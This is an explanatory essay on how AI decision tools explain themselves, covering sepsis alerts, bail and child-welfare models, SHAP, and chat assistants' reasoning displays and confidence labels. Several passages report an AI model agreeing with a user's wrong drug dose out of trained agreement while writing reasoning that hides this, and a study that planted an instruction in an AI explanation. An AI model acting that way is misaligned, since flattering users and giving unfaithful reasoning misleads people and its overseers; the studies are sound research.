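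The interviews are also limited evidence of acceptance. Using the app was part of the nurses' job, so their continuous use shows that they found it workable, not that they would have chosen it. Four of the 15 people Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped develop the system. Neither research group reports how often physicians agreed with the nurse's call or compares the system with a version that gave reasons.

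### Treatment and deaths since the launch

In June 2019 Duke extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals. Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports the pilot's preliminary results. Completion of the standard treatment averaged 28% from 2016 until the third quarter of 2018, and 63% over the following two quarters.

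The gain may be smaller than it looks. Between March and August 2018, 51% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours, according to the implementation paper by Sendak and colleagues. The 28% is a different measure, but if care was already improving by 2018, a baseline that goes back to 2016 exaggerates the effect. The hospital also introduced a dedicated nurse and a treatment checklist at the same time as the model, and these could account for much of the improvement.

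Duke does not appear to have published results on deaths. The registered trial ended in July 2019 with 32,003 participants, according to the registry entry on BiotechHunter, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model* linked a San Diego team's model to a 1.9-point fall in deaths, the first such result for deep learning that the team knew of. Even a clear fall in deaths at Duke would be weak evidence about the effect of hiding the model, because *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) found lower mortality with sepsis alerts in general across 22 studies.

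The best published figures on acceptance come from an alert that does give reasons. TREWS, which Johns Hopkins University developed, puts a note in the corner of the patient's record that lists the factors behind the warning. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* reports that staff at five hospital sites evaluated 89% of its alerts. For most systems, the reported response rate is between 6% and 45%, according to researchers quoted in Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. The company that sells TREWS also says the system cut false alarms tenfold, so the list of reasons may explain only part of the high response rate. Still, TREWS shows that an alert can give reasons without putting off busy staff.

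### Epic's model, which hospitals trusted too

Trust in an institution can be misplaced. Epic, whose record software serves more than half of patients in the United States, includes its own sepsis model. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their hospital's patients and reported in 2021 that it missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases.

Users could not have learned this from the alerts. The model sends no alert for a patient it misses, so even a perfect explanation would have reached staff only for the patients it flagged. To find the misses, someone has to check the model against the records of all patients, as Duke did before its launch. Epic replied, in a news report held by the AI Incident Database, that more than 2,300 hospitals could see its models and supporting documents. That gives the information to the people who buy and run the software, but it doesn't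 help a doctor at the bedside unless somebody acts on it.

Showing reasons would have helped doctors spot another weakness. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Epic's model did no better than a coin toss when researchers there gave it only data from before patients had received treatment or tests. Much of its apparent skill probably came from signs that doctors were already worried. If an alert had listed "antibiotics started, blood culture ordered" as its reasons, a doctor would have seen that it contained nothing new.

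A critical care physician objected in AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes* that critics had ignored hospitals where Epic's model improved care. The model may have helped at some hospitals, since even a weak model can prompt staff to act sooner. But a hospital would need its own data to know whether the model had improved its care.

Duke's model has held up much better at other hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it at four community sites, where it scored 0.906 to 0.960 on the accuracy measure used in the Model Facts sheet. A model that relies on doctors' orders can also score well on that measure, so the result doesn't show whether Duke's model warns doctors of anything they don't already suspect. A physician who gets a phone call about an alert also can't tell whether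 the hidden model behind it was well tested.

### Rudin's case for models that people can follow

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke, argues that designers of systems for serious decisions should build a model people can follow from the start, instead of using a black box with or without an explanation. According to Rudin, an explanation added afterwards can never match the model completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. It must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users can't tell which. Rudin also disputes that accuracy requires a black box. Where the data consist of meaningful measurements, as medical records largely do, careful work often produces a simple model that does about as well.

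A sepsis model of this kind might be a scorecard. In a hypothetical version, a fast pulse could count for one point, confusion for two and high lactate for three, and the nurse would call the physician when the total reached four. The nurse could then answer "Why did you call?" in a sentence, and nobody would think that the system searched for keywords.

The Duke team assumed that it had to choose between a model clinical leaders could follow and one that performed better. The leaders accepted the second, and the network beat the older warning score by a wide margin. But nobody had fitted that score to Duke's patients, so it was easy to beat. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* adds that the model outperformed "other standard machine learning techniques", some of which may have been fairly simple.

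The model's complexity may have helped less than the team expected. The original design included an extra statistical step to fill in readings between measurements, but the developers left it out at launch because performance hardly suffered. A fair test of Rudin's claim would compare the network with the best scorecard that could be built from the same records. If the scorecard raised only a few more false alarms, hiding the reasons would be hard to justify.

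### Law students who approved a model they would have rejected

Rudin's warning about explanations added afterwards has experimental support. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether releasing that person on bail would be risky. The students most wanted the model to use past jail terms and missed court dates, and most wanted it not to use race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but not past jail terms or missed court dates. The model was a set of if-then rules, so they could show some students exactly how it worked.

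They also wrote three explanations, each a different set of rules that imitated the model's predictions. An explanation's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the model. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
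|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

An explanation can leave out race and still match the model's answers because other facts stand in for it. If everyone in one neighbourhood were of one race, a rule about the neighbourhood would give the same answers as a rule about race. An explanation with high fidelity may therefore still leave out what the model uses. The students had also read a warning that the explanations were not causal, but it evidently didn't protect them.

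The groups had only about ten people each, but a gap between 9% and 88% is too wide to be due to chance. However, Lakkaraju and Bastani were trying to mislead, which a hospital's developers would not do. The students also judged whether to deploy a model, which is a question for a hospital's managers, while a nurse has to judge one alert at a time.

The result supports Duke's decision not to attach an explanation to its network, since a plausible but wrong one could have led people to trust the model more than it deserved. It doesn't justify hiding how a model works, because nearly all the students who saw the real rules rejected the model. Six other students could ask for different explanations of the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

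The nurses at Duke also gave reasons that might not have been the model's. A physician who took "his lactate is high" as an explanation of how the network worked could have been as wrong as the law students. But the physician only had to decide about one man with a cough, not approve the network, and could look up his lactate and examine him.

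## Child-welfare screeners and office workers who do not want model details

Physicians at Duke sometimes asked why the model had flagged a patient, and nobody could tell them. By contrast, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, built several explanation screens for social workers in a Colorado county. The social workers relied on one of the screens almost every time and showed hardly any interest in how the model worked.

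The social workers were call screeners, who decide whether a local child protection agency in the United States will investigate a report of possible child abuse or neglect or only record it. Missing a real case can leave a child in danger, while a needless investigation can distress a family for years and damage the parents' careers. In 2018 agencies investigated 56% of the reports they received and found abuse or neglect in about one in six of those investigations.

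The county was introducing a model that uses 461 facts about a family, such as the parents' ages, past reports and court cases. It estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years and converts this to a score from 1 to 20. A team of screeners spends five to ten minutes on a case, mostly going over the details, and decides after a minute or two of discussion.

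### What screeners asked for and what they used

Zytek and colleagues first watched 19 screeners, in three teams, reconsider real past cases with only the score to help them. The teams tended to ignore the score when it contradicted their own view. One team said it didn't understand the score's meaning well enough to use it accurately. In later interviews, screeners were confident that they would want to know why the model made its predictions, and they also wanted to know what steps it took.

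The researchers then designed five pages of extra information. They dropped the one showing similar past cases because agencies discourage screeners from basing decisions on such cases. Thirteen screeners tested the other four on written reports from real cases. After each decision, they marked which pages had helped. Twelve data scientists and social scientists with no screening experience had already done the same test.

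| Page | What it shows | Helpful to screeners (73 case reviews) | Helpful to non-experts (75 case reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case details | How much each fact about this child raised or lowered the score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Sandbox | How the score would change if some facts were different | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Past predictions | What earlier children with a given score were like, and how many the authorities removed from home | 20.5% | 8.0% |
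| Factor importance | Which facts matter most to the model in general, with its type and performance | 0% | 0% |

Zytek and colleagues suggest that screeners had no time for several pages, and that a page about the model in general has little to do with the child they are discussing. The sandbox helps only someone with a particular "what if" question, and otherwise mostly repeats the case details. Screeners also worried that colleagues would read the sandbox as advice about what to change in a family's life, although the model does not identify causes.

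The case page, by contrast, matched how the teams already worked. Before they had the model, they listed the "risk factors" and "protective factors" in a case and weighed them against each other. Zytek and colleagues used the same two terms, cut the list from over 400 facts to the ten that mattered most, and added a view that showed risk and protective factors side by side.

The test somewhat favored the case page, which opened by default and may have received some of its votes because of its position. The factor-importance page is the same for every case, so a screener who has read it once has no reason to mark it as helpful the next time. Screeners thought it would suit training. Still, neither point is likely to explain a gap between 67 votes out of 73 and none.

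Zytek and colleagues conclude that screeners had almost no interest in the model itself, and that even when they asked to know its steps, they mostly wanted a broad overview. That seems right about how the model works, but screeners did need to know what the score predicts. A team that takes a 15 to mean "probably abused" when it refers to later removal from home could misuse the score on every case. One line next to the score is enough to explain this.

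It's unclear whether the case page improved decisions. The researchers used artificial data for the children, so there were no real outcomes to compare the decisions with, and no group of screeners took the same test without the extra pages. When screeners explained why they had trusted the model, they mentioned the case page in 21 answers and a match between the score and their own intuition in ten. The law students who approved a biased model also trusted an explanation because it named the facts they wanted to see, so a plausible list of factors is weak evidence that a score is right.

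### How a factor gets its share of the score

The numbers on the case page come from SHAP, a method of feature attribution that compares a child with the average child in the data. For a model that simply adds up weighted facts, and whose facts are unrelated to each other, the calculation is short:

contribution = weight × (this child's value − the average value)

In an invented example, a model starts at 2 points and uses three facts. The average child in the data scores 6.

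| Fact | Weight | Average child | This child | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of past reports | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 × (1 − 3) = −2 |
| Under one year old (1 = yes) | 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 × (1 − 0.1) = +3.6 |
| Earlier removal from home (1 = yes) | 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 3 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.6 |

The contributions add up to +1, so this child's score is 7. The screen would show the child's age as a risk factor and the single past report as a protective factor.

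Few people would consider a past report of abuse protective, but one report lowers the score here because the average child in the data has three. If the developers had compared each child with all children in the county, who average perhaps 0.1 reports, the same report would have contributed +0.9. Both numbers are correct, but a screener can't interpret them without knowing the comparison group.

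The calculation is harder when facts interact. Suppose a model gives 6 points to a typical child, 8 if the child is an infant, 7 if a parent has a criminal record, and 13 if both are true. If we add the infant's age first, the age is worth 2 points and the record is worth 5. If we add the record first, the record is worth 1 point and the age is worth 6. SHAP averages over every order, so the age gets 4 points and the record gets 3, which together account for the rise from 6 to 13. These averages are called Shapley values, after a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

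A model's calculation can look absurd even when it is correct. One participant in the Sibyl tests noticed that two missing parental birth dates had lowered the score, and said they "can't imagine" that this was protective. The model had presumably learned a quirk of the county's record-keeping. The explanation was useful because it gave the participant a good reason to doubt the score.

### Customers who could not interpret the values

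Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people at smaller organizations that use machine learning. One was the technology chief of a consulting company that gave its customers Shapley values to increase their trust, but the customers did not know how to interpret the values, and the company had to design a new display for each type of data. A data scientist at a pet-care company tried two kinds of feature attribution and found neither helped end users.

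The same kind of number helped the screeners but confused the consultants' customers. Hopkins and Booth don't describe what the customers saw, so any explanation is a guess, but the wording and selection of facts on the Sibyl page probably mattered a great deal. Screeners were also confused at first. They disliked facts marked "true" or "false", and they found contradictions when a child's age appeared both as a number and as a set of age groups. Zytek and colleagues fixed this by merging the age entries and writing out plain statements such as "child does not have siblings". The screeners also knew beforehand what the facts meant for a child's safety.

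### A help-desk form that nobody wanted explained

Some users are not interested in explanations. A design post on SAP Community, the business-software company SAP's online forum, describes a test in which people reported an email problem to their IT department. The software read each description and suggested categories for the ticket. The designers had done their best to make the suggestions transparent, but none of the participants were interested in the explanation.

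The designers gave three reasons. A wrong category did little harm, everyone found a suitable category among the top three suggestions, and changing the category was quick. The post doesn't give the number of participants, so the test may have been very small, but the reasons make sense. Suppose one suggestion in 20 is wrong and fixing it takes a minute. Users who ignore the explanations then spend an average of three seconds per ticket on corrections, which is less time than reading an explanation takes.

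*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites similar findings on harder tasks. In five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Anyone who knows what is wrong with their email can pick the category faster than they can evaluate the AI's reason for its choice.

The post contrasts the ticket with a ranked list of suppliers shown to a purchaser. The purchaser may want to know why supplier B has its score, or why a favourite supplier is missing, because a bad choice is expensive and they have to answer for it. SAP's designers recommend showing a short reason with more detail a click away, but they report no test of the supplier screen.

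### Atlanta's fire inspectors

Fire inspectors face higher stakes than someone filing a ticket, but the tool Atlanta's fire department received came with little explanation of its scores. *Firebird* (Madaio, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used 58 facts about commercial buildings to predict which would catch fire. The team converted the raw output, a number between 0 and 1, to a score from 1 to 10 because the fire officers found that easier to work with. They then grouped the scores into low (1), medium (2 to 5) and high risk (6 to 10).

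They chose the cut-offs partly to suit the department's workload. The department could manage the 69 properties rated high risk and the 402 rated medium risk, whereas inspecting all 6,096 uninspected properties would have more than tripled its yearly inspections. The bands are close to guidance, since "high risk" effectively means "go here first". Inspectors could also see each property on a map, with its address, use, score, and the date of any fire or inspection.

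Explaining the scores would probably have added little. The best predictors in one of the team's models were floor size and land area, and inspectors can see for themselves that a building is large. Another model relied on particular neighbourhoods and owners instead, so the reasons would have depended on which model the team picked. Inspectors also find out whether a building is dangerous by visiting it.

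The department sent inspectors to the 69 high-risk properties, where they found 48 violations of the fire code. Fifteen of the businesses had closed, and 14 properties turned out not to need a permit. Madaio and colleagues don't report how many violations a normal round of inspections finds, so it is unclear whether 48 is an improvement.

The result also gives little evidence of whether individual inspectors accepted the tool, because the department assigned them the properties. Paleyes and colleagues credited the clear presentation with avoiding resistance. Madaio and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the map was new to the inspectors' routine, which was itself a barrier to adoption, and that inspectors had no clear incentive to do more inspections.

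### Reasons behind a click

Designers who can't predict which users will want an explanation can put it behind a link. Microsoft's *Guideline 11* recommends this, telling designers to let users access an explanation of why an AI system behaved as it did. The guideline comes with a warning that the mere presence of an explanation can raise trust, and so lead people to rely on the system when it is wrong. A link might have the same effect on people who never click it.

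Most people don't open explanations when little is at stake. ter Hoeve, Odijk and colleagues (2018), in *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System*, ran a 14-day test on Blendle, a news app that picked articles for each reader. Readers had said in earlier research that they wanted explanations. During the test they opened about 3.5 explanations for every 100 articles they read, and those who opened any opened fewer than two on average.

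Half the readers got reasons that reflected what had moved the article up the list. The others got plausible lines such as "you seem to like a long read every now and then", which might have had nothing to do with the ranking. The two groups read about the same amount, and the true reasons did not attract significantly more clicks. Ter Hoeve and colleagues concluded that the company could safely switch to true reasons. The result also suggests that a company could give false reasons for some time without readers noticing.

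People open more of the material behind an AI's answer when they have something to check. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants had to click to see the documents behind the verdict, yet they named them as the most useful information on the screen, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation. However, they were paid to do this task, and in an early trial, people given unlimited time read the documents and ignored the AI altogether. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked on ordinary source links only 22% to 28% of the time.

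The kind of explanation also matters. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, 2013) gave 17 people song recommendations with explanations on paper. For almost every song, participants consulted the sheet on why it was recommended, but they rarely looked at the sheet on how the whole system worked. Half of those who used the general sheet described the process correctly, a larger share than for any other sheet. They suggest showing the specific reason and offering the general explanation on request.

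They also found that explanations can be too simple. Participants who got reasons based on a single feature of the song, much like the one-line reasons in commercial apps, trusted them least. One couldn't understand why loudness kept coming up in the explanation.

Showing reasons automatically doesn't get people to read them either. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had 283 people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion. They spent about half as long on it when the AI agreed with them.

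The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so it was reasonable for people to skip it. Gregor and Benbasat had concluded decades earlier that people want explanations when something looks odd. But a person and an AI can agree and both be wrong, and then nobody reads the explanation that might have revealed the error.

### Which users benefit from reasons

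In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the same written explanation affected people differently. The figures below cover cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first answer.

| Written explanation shown to | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People without experience of AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| People with experience of AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

The text persuaded people without experience almost equally well whether it was right or wrong. People with experience were better at telling right from wrong text, but they also rejected about half of the good advice.

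*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that explanations can improve performance, particularly for novices. This is compatible with novices relying heavily on the AI, since a person who follows nearly all advice will do better whenever the AI is right more often than they are. A screener with years of experience has more to lose by deferring. In the Sibyl tests, non-experts said they had relied heavily on the model in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for screeners. One non-expert said they had no idea what was going on and deferred completely to the model.

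Personality is a less reliable guide. Researchers often measure "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys thinking hard. Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in it when they judged loan applications. Much like the screeners, both groups looked to the facts of the loan first, explanations second and information about the AI last. In a separate experiment by Cau and Spano (2025), when the AI was wrong and unsure, explanations of single predictions reduced overreliance among people who enjoy thinking less and increased it among people who enjoy it more, the reverse of what one might expect.

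Cau and Spano (2025) also looked at curiosity, in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. People who scored higher on one curiosity scale requested the AI's assistance less often. People who did request it were less confident. Cau and Spano suggest that asking may undermine confidence, but people may instead ask because they are already unsure, which would be a sensible way to use on-demand explanations.

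Given these results, sorting users by personality traits such as curiosity about AI seems less useful to a designer than considering how bad a mistake would be, whether the user can check the answer, and how much the user already knows.

### The family that never sees the screen

All of this concerns end users, but a wrong decision often harms someone else. Parents who face a needless investigation may badly want to know what information the model used about them, but they never see the case page, and a screener who never opens it loses nothing. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, distinguish between a system's engineers, its operators and the people it decides about, and argue that no single explanation can satisfy all of them.

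Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of how people see decisions made by AI, wanted explanations for a practical reason. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one said. An explanation seemed unnecessary to them in some situations, such as when the reason was obvious or when they wouldn't expect one from a human. For important decisions, European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", according to *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022). That law does not cover a county in Colorado, but a family there has the same interest in an explanation.

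As the objection shows, the SAP rule that low risk makes explanations unnecessary fails to specify whose risk counts. An executive at a medical diagnostics startup told Hopkins and Booth that the model's blind spots were "low risk" because the worst result was a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. As Hopkins and Booth point out, the patient might disagree. The rule works for the help-desk ticket because the user is also the person affected.

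But an agency can meet this objection by storing the reasons and producing them when someone appeals, without showing them to busy screeners. A list of the facts behind the score would be especially useful, because a family could spot a past report that belonged to somebody else. The team that made the decision would have to give its own reasons too. Agencies would also have to check a sample of the stored explanations, because if hardly anyone opens them, an error could go unnoticed for years until a family needs to rely on the explanation.

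## Chat assistants that show their reasons to the public

A child-welfare agency can keep the reasons for a score on file until a family appeals, but someone who asks a chat assistant about a drug dose often has only the screen to go on, so what appears beside the answer has to help them decide whether to believe it. The companies that make the leading assistants show only part of what goes into an answer, and since early 2025 they have moved in different directions on how much to show.

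### What can appear beside an answer

Suppose a user asks for the usual starting dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, and the assistant answers "100 mg twice a day". The screen could add any of these:

- A written justification, which is an argument for the answer that a model writes once the answer exists. It might point out that a high first dose can make blood pressure fall too far.
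- The reasoning text. Many models now write out their working before they answer, which improves their results on hard problems. The working can run to many pages.
- A summary of the reasoning text.
- Sources, such as a link to the drug's official label or a quotation from it.
- A confidence signal, such as "high confidence" or "85%".

The reasoning text and its summary look like model explanations, because they seem to show how the model arrived at 100 mg. The justification is about the drug, and resembles the justifications in Ye and Johnson's experiment. The sources don't describe the model at all. A user who doesn't care how the assistant works can still check the number against the label.

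### What the leading products show and hide

Most of the companies' documents are for developers, who build products on the models and choose what to pass on to end users.

| | Raw reasoning | Summary for developers | The company's own app |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hidden | Only if they ask | ChatGPT shows a filtered summary |
| Anthropic | Hidden | Only if they ask, on newer models | Claude shows a summary behind a click |
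| Google | Hidden | Only if they ask | Gemini offers related sources and a double-check |

OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes GPT-5.5, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes models up to Gemini 3.5, so some details may have changed since. Google's help pages list the options in the Gemini app. Anthropic's *Using extended thinking*, which covers the Claude app, dates from the Claude 4 models. It describes a timer that runs while the model works and a "Thinking" section that the user can expand. Sometimes Anthropic's safety systems flag something in the text, and it stops early with a message that the rest is unavailable.

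In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI discusses models that anyone can download. Developers who run these models receive the raw reasoning, but OpenAI tells them not to show it to end users because it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's private instructions to the model. OpenAI recommends showing a summary instead, as ChatGPT does, with a second model that reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content.

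Anthropic worries more about copying. According to its *Preserved thinking*, the company encrypts the reasoning to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on the original model's output without permission, often through thousands of fake accounts. The copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards against misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. Encryption also protects any private information in the reasoning if a transcript leaks.

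Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting gives developers the model's raw reasoning. They can get a summary, written by a different model from the one that answered. For newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, they get the summary only if they request it. Anthropic says the main benefit of leaving it out is that the answer starts to appear sooner.

Rivals have also influenced how much reasoning companies show. eWeek's *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* reported that OpenAI began showing more of one model's reasoning after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which displayed its own. Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who wrote that the new text wasn't the raw reasoning but was "a big step closer". Brown added that watching the reasoning live had usually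 been the "aha" moment for people who saw an earlier model before its release.

Anthropic, by contrast, began showing less of its models' reasoning. An earlier Claude model displayed nearly all of its reasoning in full, but from Claude 4 on, developers receive a summary, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*.

The reasons for these decisions were safety, copying, speed and competition. Before 2026, few researchers had tested the separate question of whether people judge an answer to be better when they can see the reasoning.

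### Why the displayed reasoning may not be what decided the answer

A language model writes its reasoning one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it, and then writes the answer the same way. The reasoning influences the answer, but so do the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and the model's training, which the reasoning may leave out.

A user might ask, "My neighbour started on 500 mg, is that right?" The model might agree because its training rewarded agreement, yet give plausible medical reasons for 500 mg in its reasoning. Someone who read that reasoning would see no sign that the neighbour's dose had influenced the answer.

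Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite findings that the reasoning a model writes does not always include what led to its answer. They also cite evidence that the correctness of the reasoning is only loosely related to the correctness of the answer, and that a model can reach right answers through text that means nothing to a reader. If users see a summary of the reasoning, the model that writes the summary can also leave something out or get it wrong.

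An argument can be worth reading even if it didn't produce the answer. Suppose a user asks how fast a 2 kg block accelerates under a force of 4 newtons, and the displayed reasoning multiplies the two numbers to get 8. A reader who knows that force equals mass times acceleration can check the physics and see that the answer should be 2 m/s², whatever went on inside the model.

### Exam problems with half the answers wrong

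Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati studied what happens when people can't do that check. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but mostly not enough to solve the problems. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

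The researchers divided the participants into five groups of about 25. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning, and another saw a summary of that reasoning by a different model. The last two groups saw text that a third model had written afterwards, with one group seeing an argument for the answer and the other seeing arguments for and against it.

| What the group saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
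|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the paper's data, people who saw reasoning text accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. This conflicts with the abstract, which concludes that reasoning text and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The result for one-sided arguments fits that conclusion better, but they raised the acceptance of wrong answers by only about four percentage points.

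The paper also defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It reports that reasoning and one-sided arguments raised this share compared with the answer alone. Yet the share was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% among those who saw the full reasoning.

People shown arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. The total number of answers accepted did not change, so they also accepted more right ones. This is a good sign, but the evidence is thin. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and the drop in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The rise in right answers accepted with the full reasoning is a little over two standard errors, but that calculation overstates the evidence because it treats one person's four judgements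 as independent.

The better display also depends on how often the AI is right. If the same rates held for an assistant that was right nine times in ten, people who saw the full reasoning would judge about 72 of 100 answers correctly, compared with 66 for those who saw arguments on both sides and 59 for those who saw only the answer. Someone who accepted every answer would judge 90 correctly. For a drug dose, however, accepting one wrong answer could do more harm than doubting many right ones.

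Participants also rated whether each text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The argument for the answer rated highest, with 83% of responses calling it helpful, and the full reasoning rated lowest, with 56.5%. But a different model had written the argument without any access to how R1 had worked, so it couldn't have explained how R1 reached the answer, and in that respect it resembled a placebic explanation.

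Participants judged answers more accurately when they found the reasoning text unhelpful. Half of all the answers were wrong, but when participants found the text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Muddled reasoning seems to have made them more cautious. The summary was a weaker warning, since people who found it unhelpful judged 58.3% correctly. A summary may remove some of the confusion that would have alerted a reader, though these figures are from small groups.

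Participants who said they already knew how to solve a problem did best when they saw only the answer (80% correct). Those who had no idea how to solve it did worst with only the answer (46.7%), and got between 51% and 59% correct with any of the four texts.

### What people take "85% confident" to mean

A confidence signal is much shorter than a reasoning text and appeals to people who have no time to read an argument. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied such signals alongside sources in *When Should I Trust This?*, using interviews, a survey and an experiment from 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chat assistant.

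The interviews were with eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. All of them wanted to know how confident the assistant was, and most preferred a percentage to a label like "high". But they understood the percentage in several ways:

- The chance that the answer is right.
- The share of the answer that is accurate.
- The share of the answer that comes from the source it cites.

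One participant also took high confidence to mean that the assistant had already double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that." This misreading is the riskiest, because it gives users a reason to skip the check that could catch a confident mistake. Several participants switched between meanings within an hour. The nurse planners had similar trouble with their uncertainty band.

The survey covered 1,000 US adults who used an AI system at least once a month. In the previous 30 days, 81% had received an answer they considered false or inaccurate. Almost 95% said they checked answers sometimes but not always. They mostly looked for more information online, read the sources the assistant provided or looked at what others had said on the topic. Asking the assistant about its confidence was one of the least common methods. Even so, 79% considered it important to know when an assistant was unsure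 about a health question, compared with 42% for games and role-play.

People probably overstate how much they check. The fact-checking study cites an experiment on health questions in which only about 7% of people clicked on source links.

### A label that counted as much as the truth

In the experiment, 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a question and an assistant's answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a 2 kg block, or the dose of labetalol. Each answer had a correct and a wrong version. The wrong versions told people to water the plant every day, gave the acceleration as 8, and gave the starting dose of labetalol as 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

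Some people saw no indicator. Others saw a confidence label, a more prominent confidence bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), a row of source icons, or source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 and also rated their trust in the assistant. Then they learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

| What varied | Average accuracy rating | |
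|---|---|---|
| The answer | Right: 3.78 | Wrong: 3.63 |
| The confidence signal | High: 3.77 | Low: 3.62 |
| The type of indicator | Source icons: 3.79 | Percentage: 3.66 |

Showing high or low confidence changed people's ratings as much as whether the answer was true, and both effects were small. The difference between source icons and percentages was not statistically significant. People rated the medical answer lower than the others with every indicator, so they were already warier about health.

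Learning whether the answer was right had a far larger effect. Among people who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong, and the type of indicator no longer mattered. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell more after a high-confidence signal (0.57) than after a low one (0.41), and Warren, Eser and colleagues suggest that assistants should err on the side of modest confidence. That is sensible if the alternative is false confidence, but an assistant that called every answer doubtful would be no more informative than one that called every answer certain.

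The experiment measured how persuasive these signals are, but it couldn't show whether a well-calibrated signal helps users. The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so the label didn't indicate whether the answer was right. With a well-calibrated signal, about 85% of the answers marked "85%" would be correct, so the label would give users information.

The test of sources was similarly limited, because the source icons were part of a picture and nobody could open them. People who saw the icons still reported significantly more trust than people who saw a percentage, though not significantly more than people who saw no indicator. Users may, to some extent, trust an answer more for having sources they haven't read.

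### Trusting users and doubtful users read different things

*Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, let participants open the evidence. Each participant saw eight claims, with two documents per claim. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The AI gave a verdict on each claim and a percentage for its certainty, and it was wrong on half of them.

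About a third of the participants also got the reasons for the verdict, another third got an account of what had made the AI more or less certain, and the rest got only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. Which text people got made no significant difference to whether they used the verdict. Overall, people used it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

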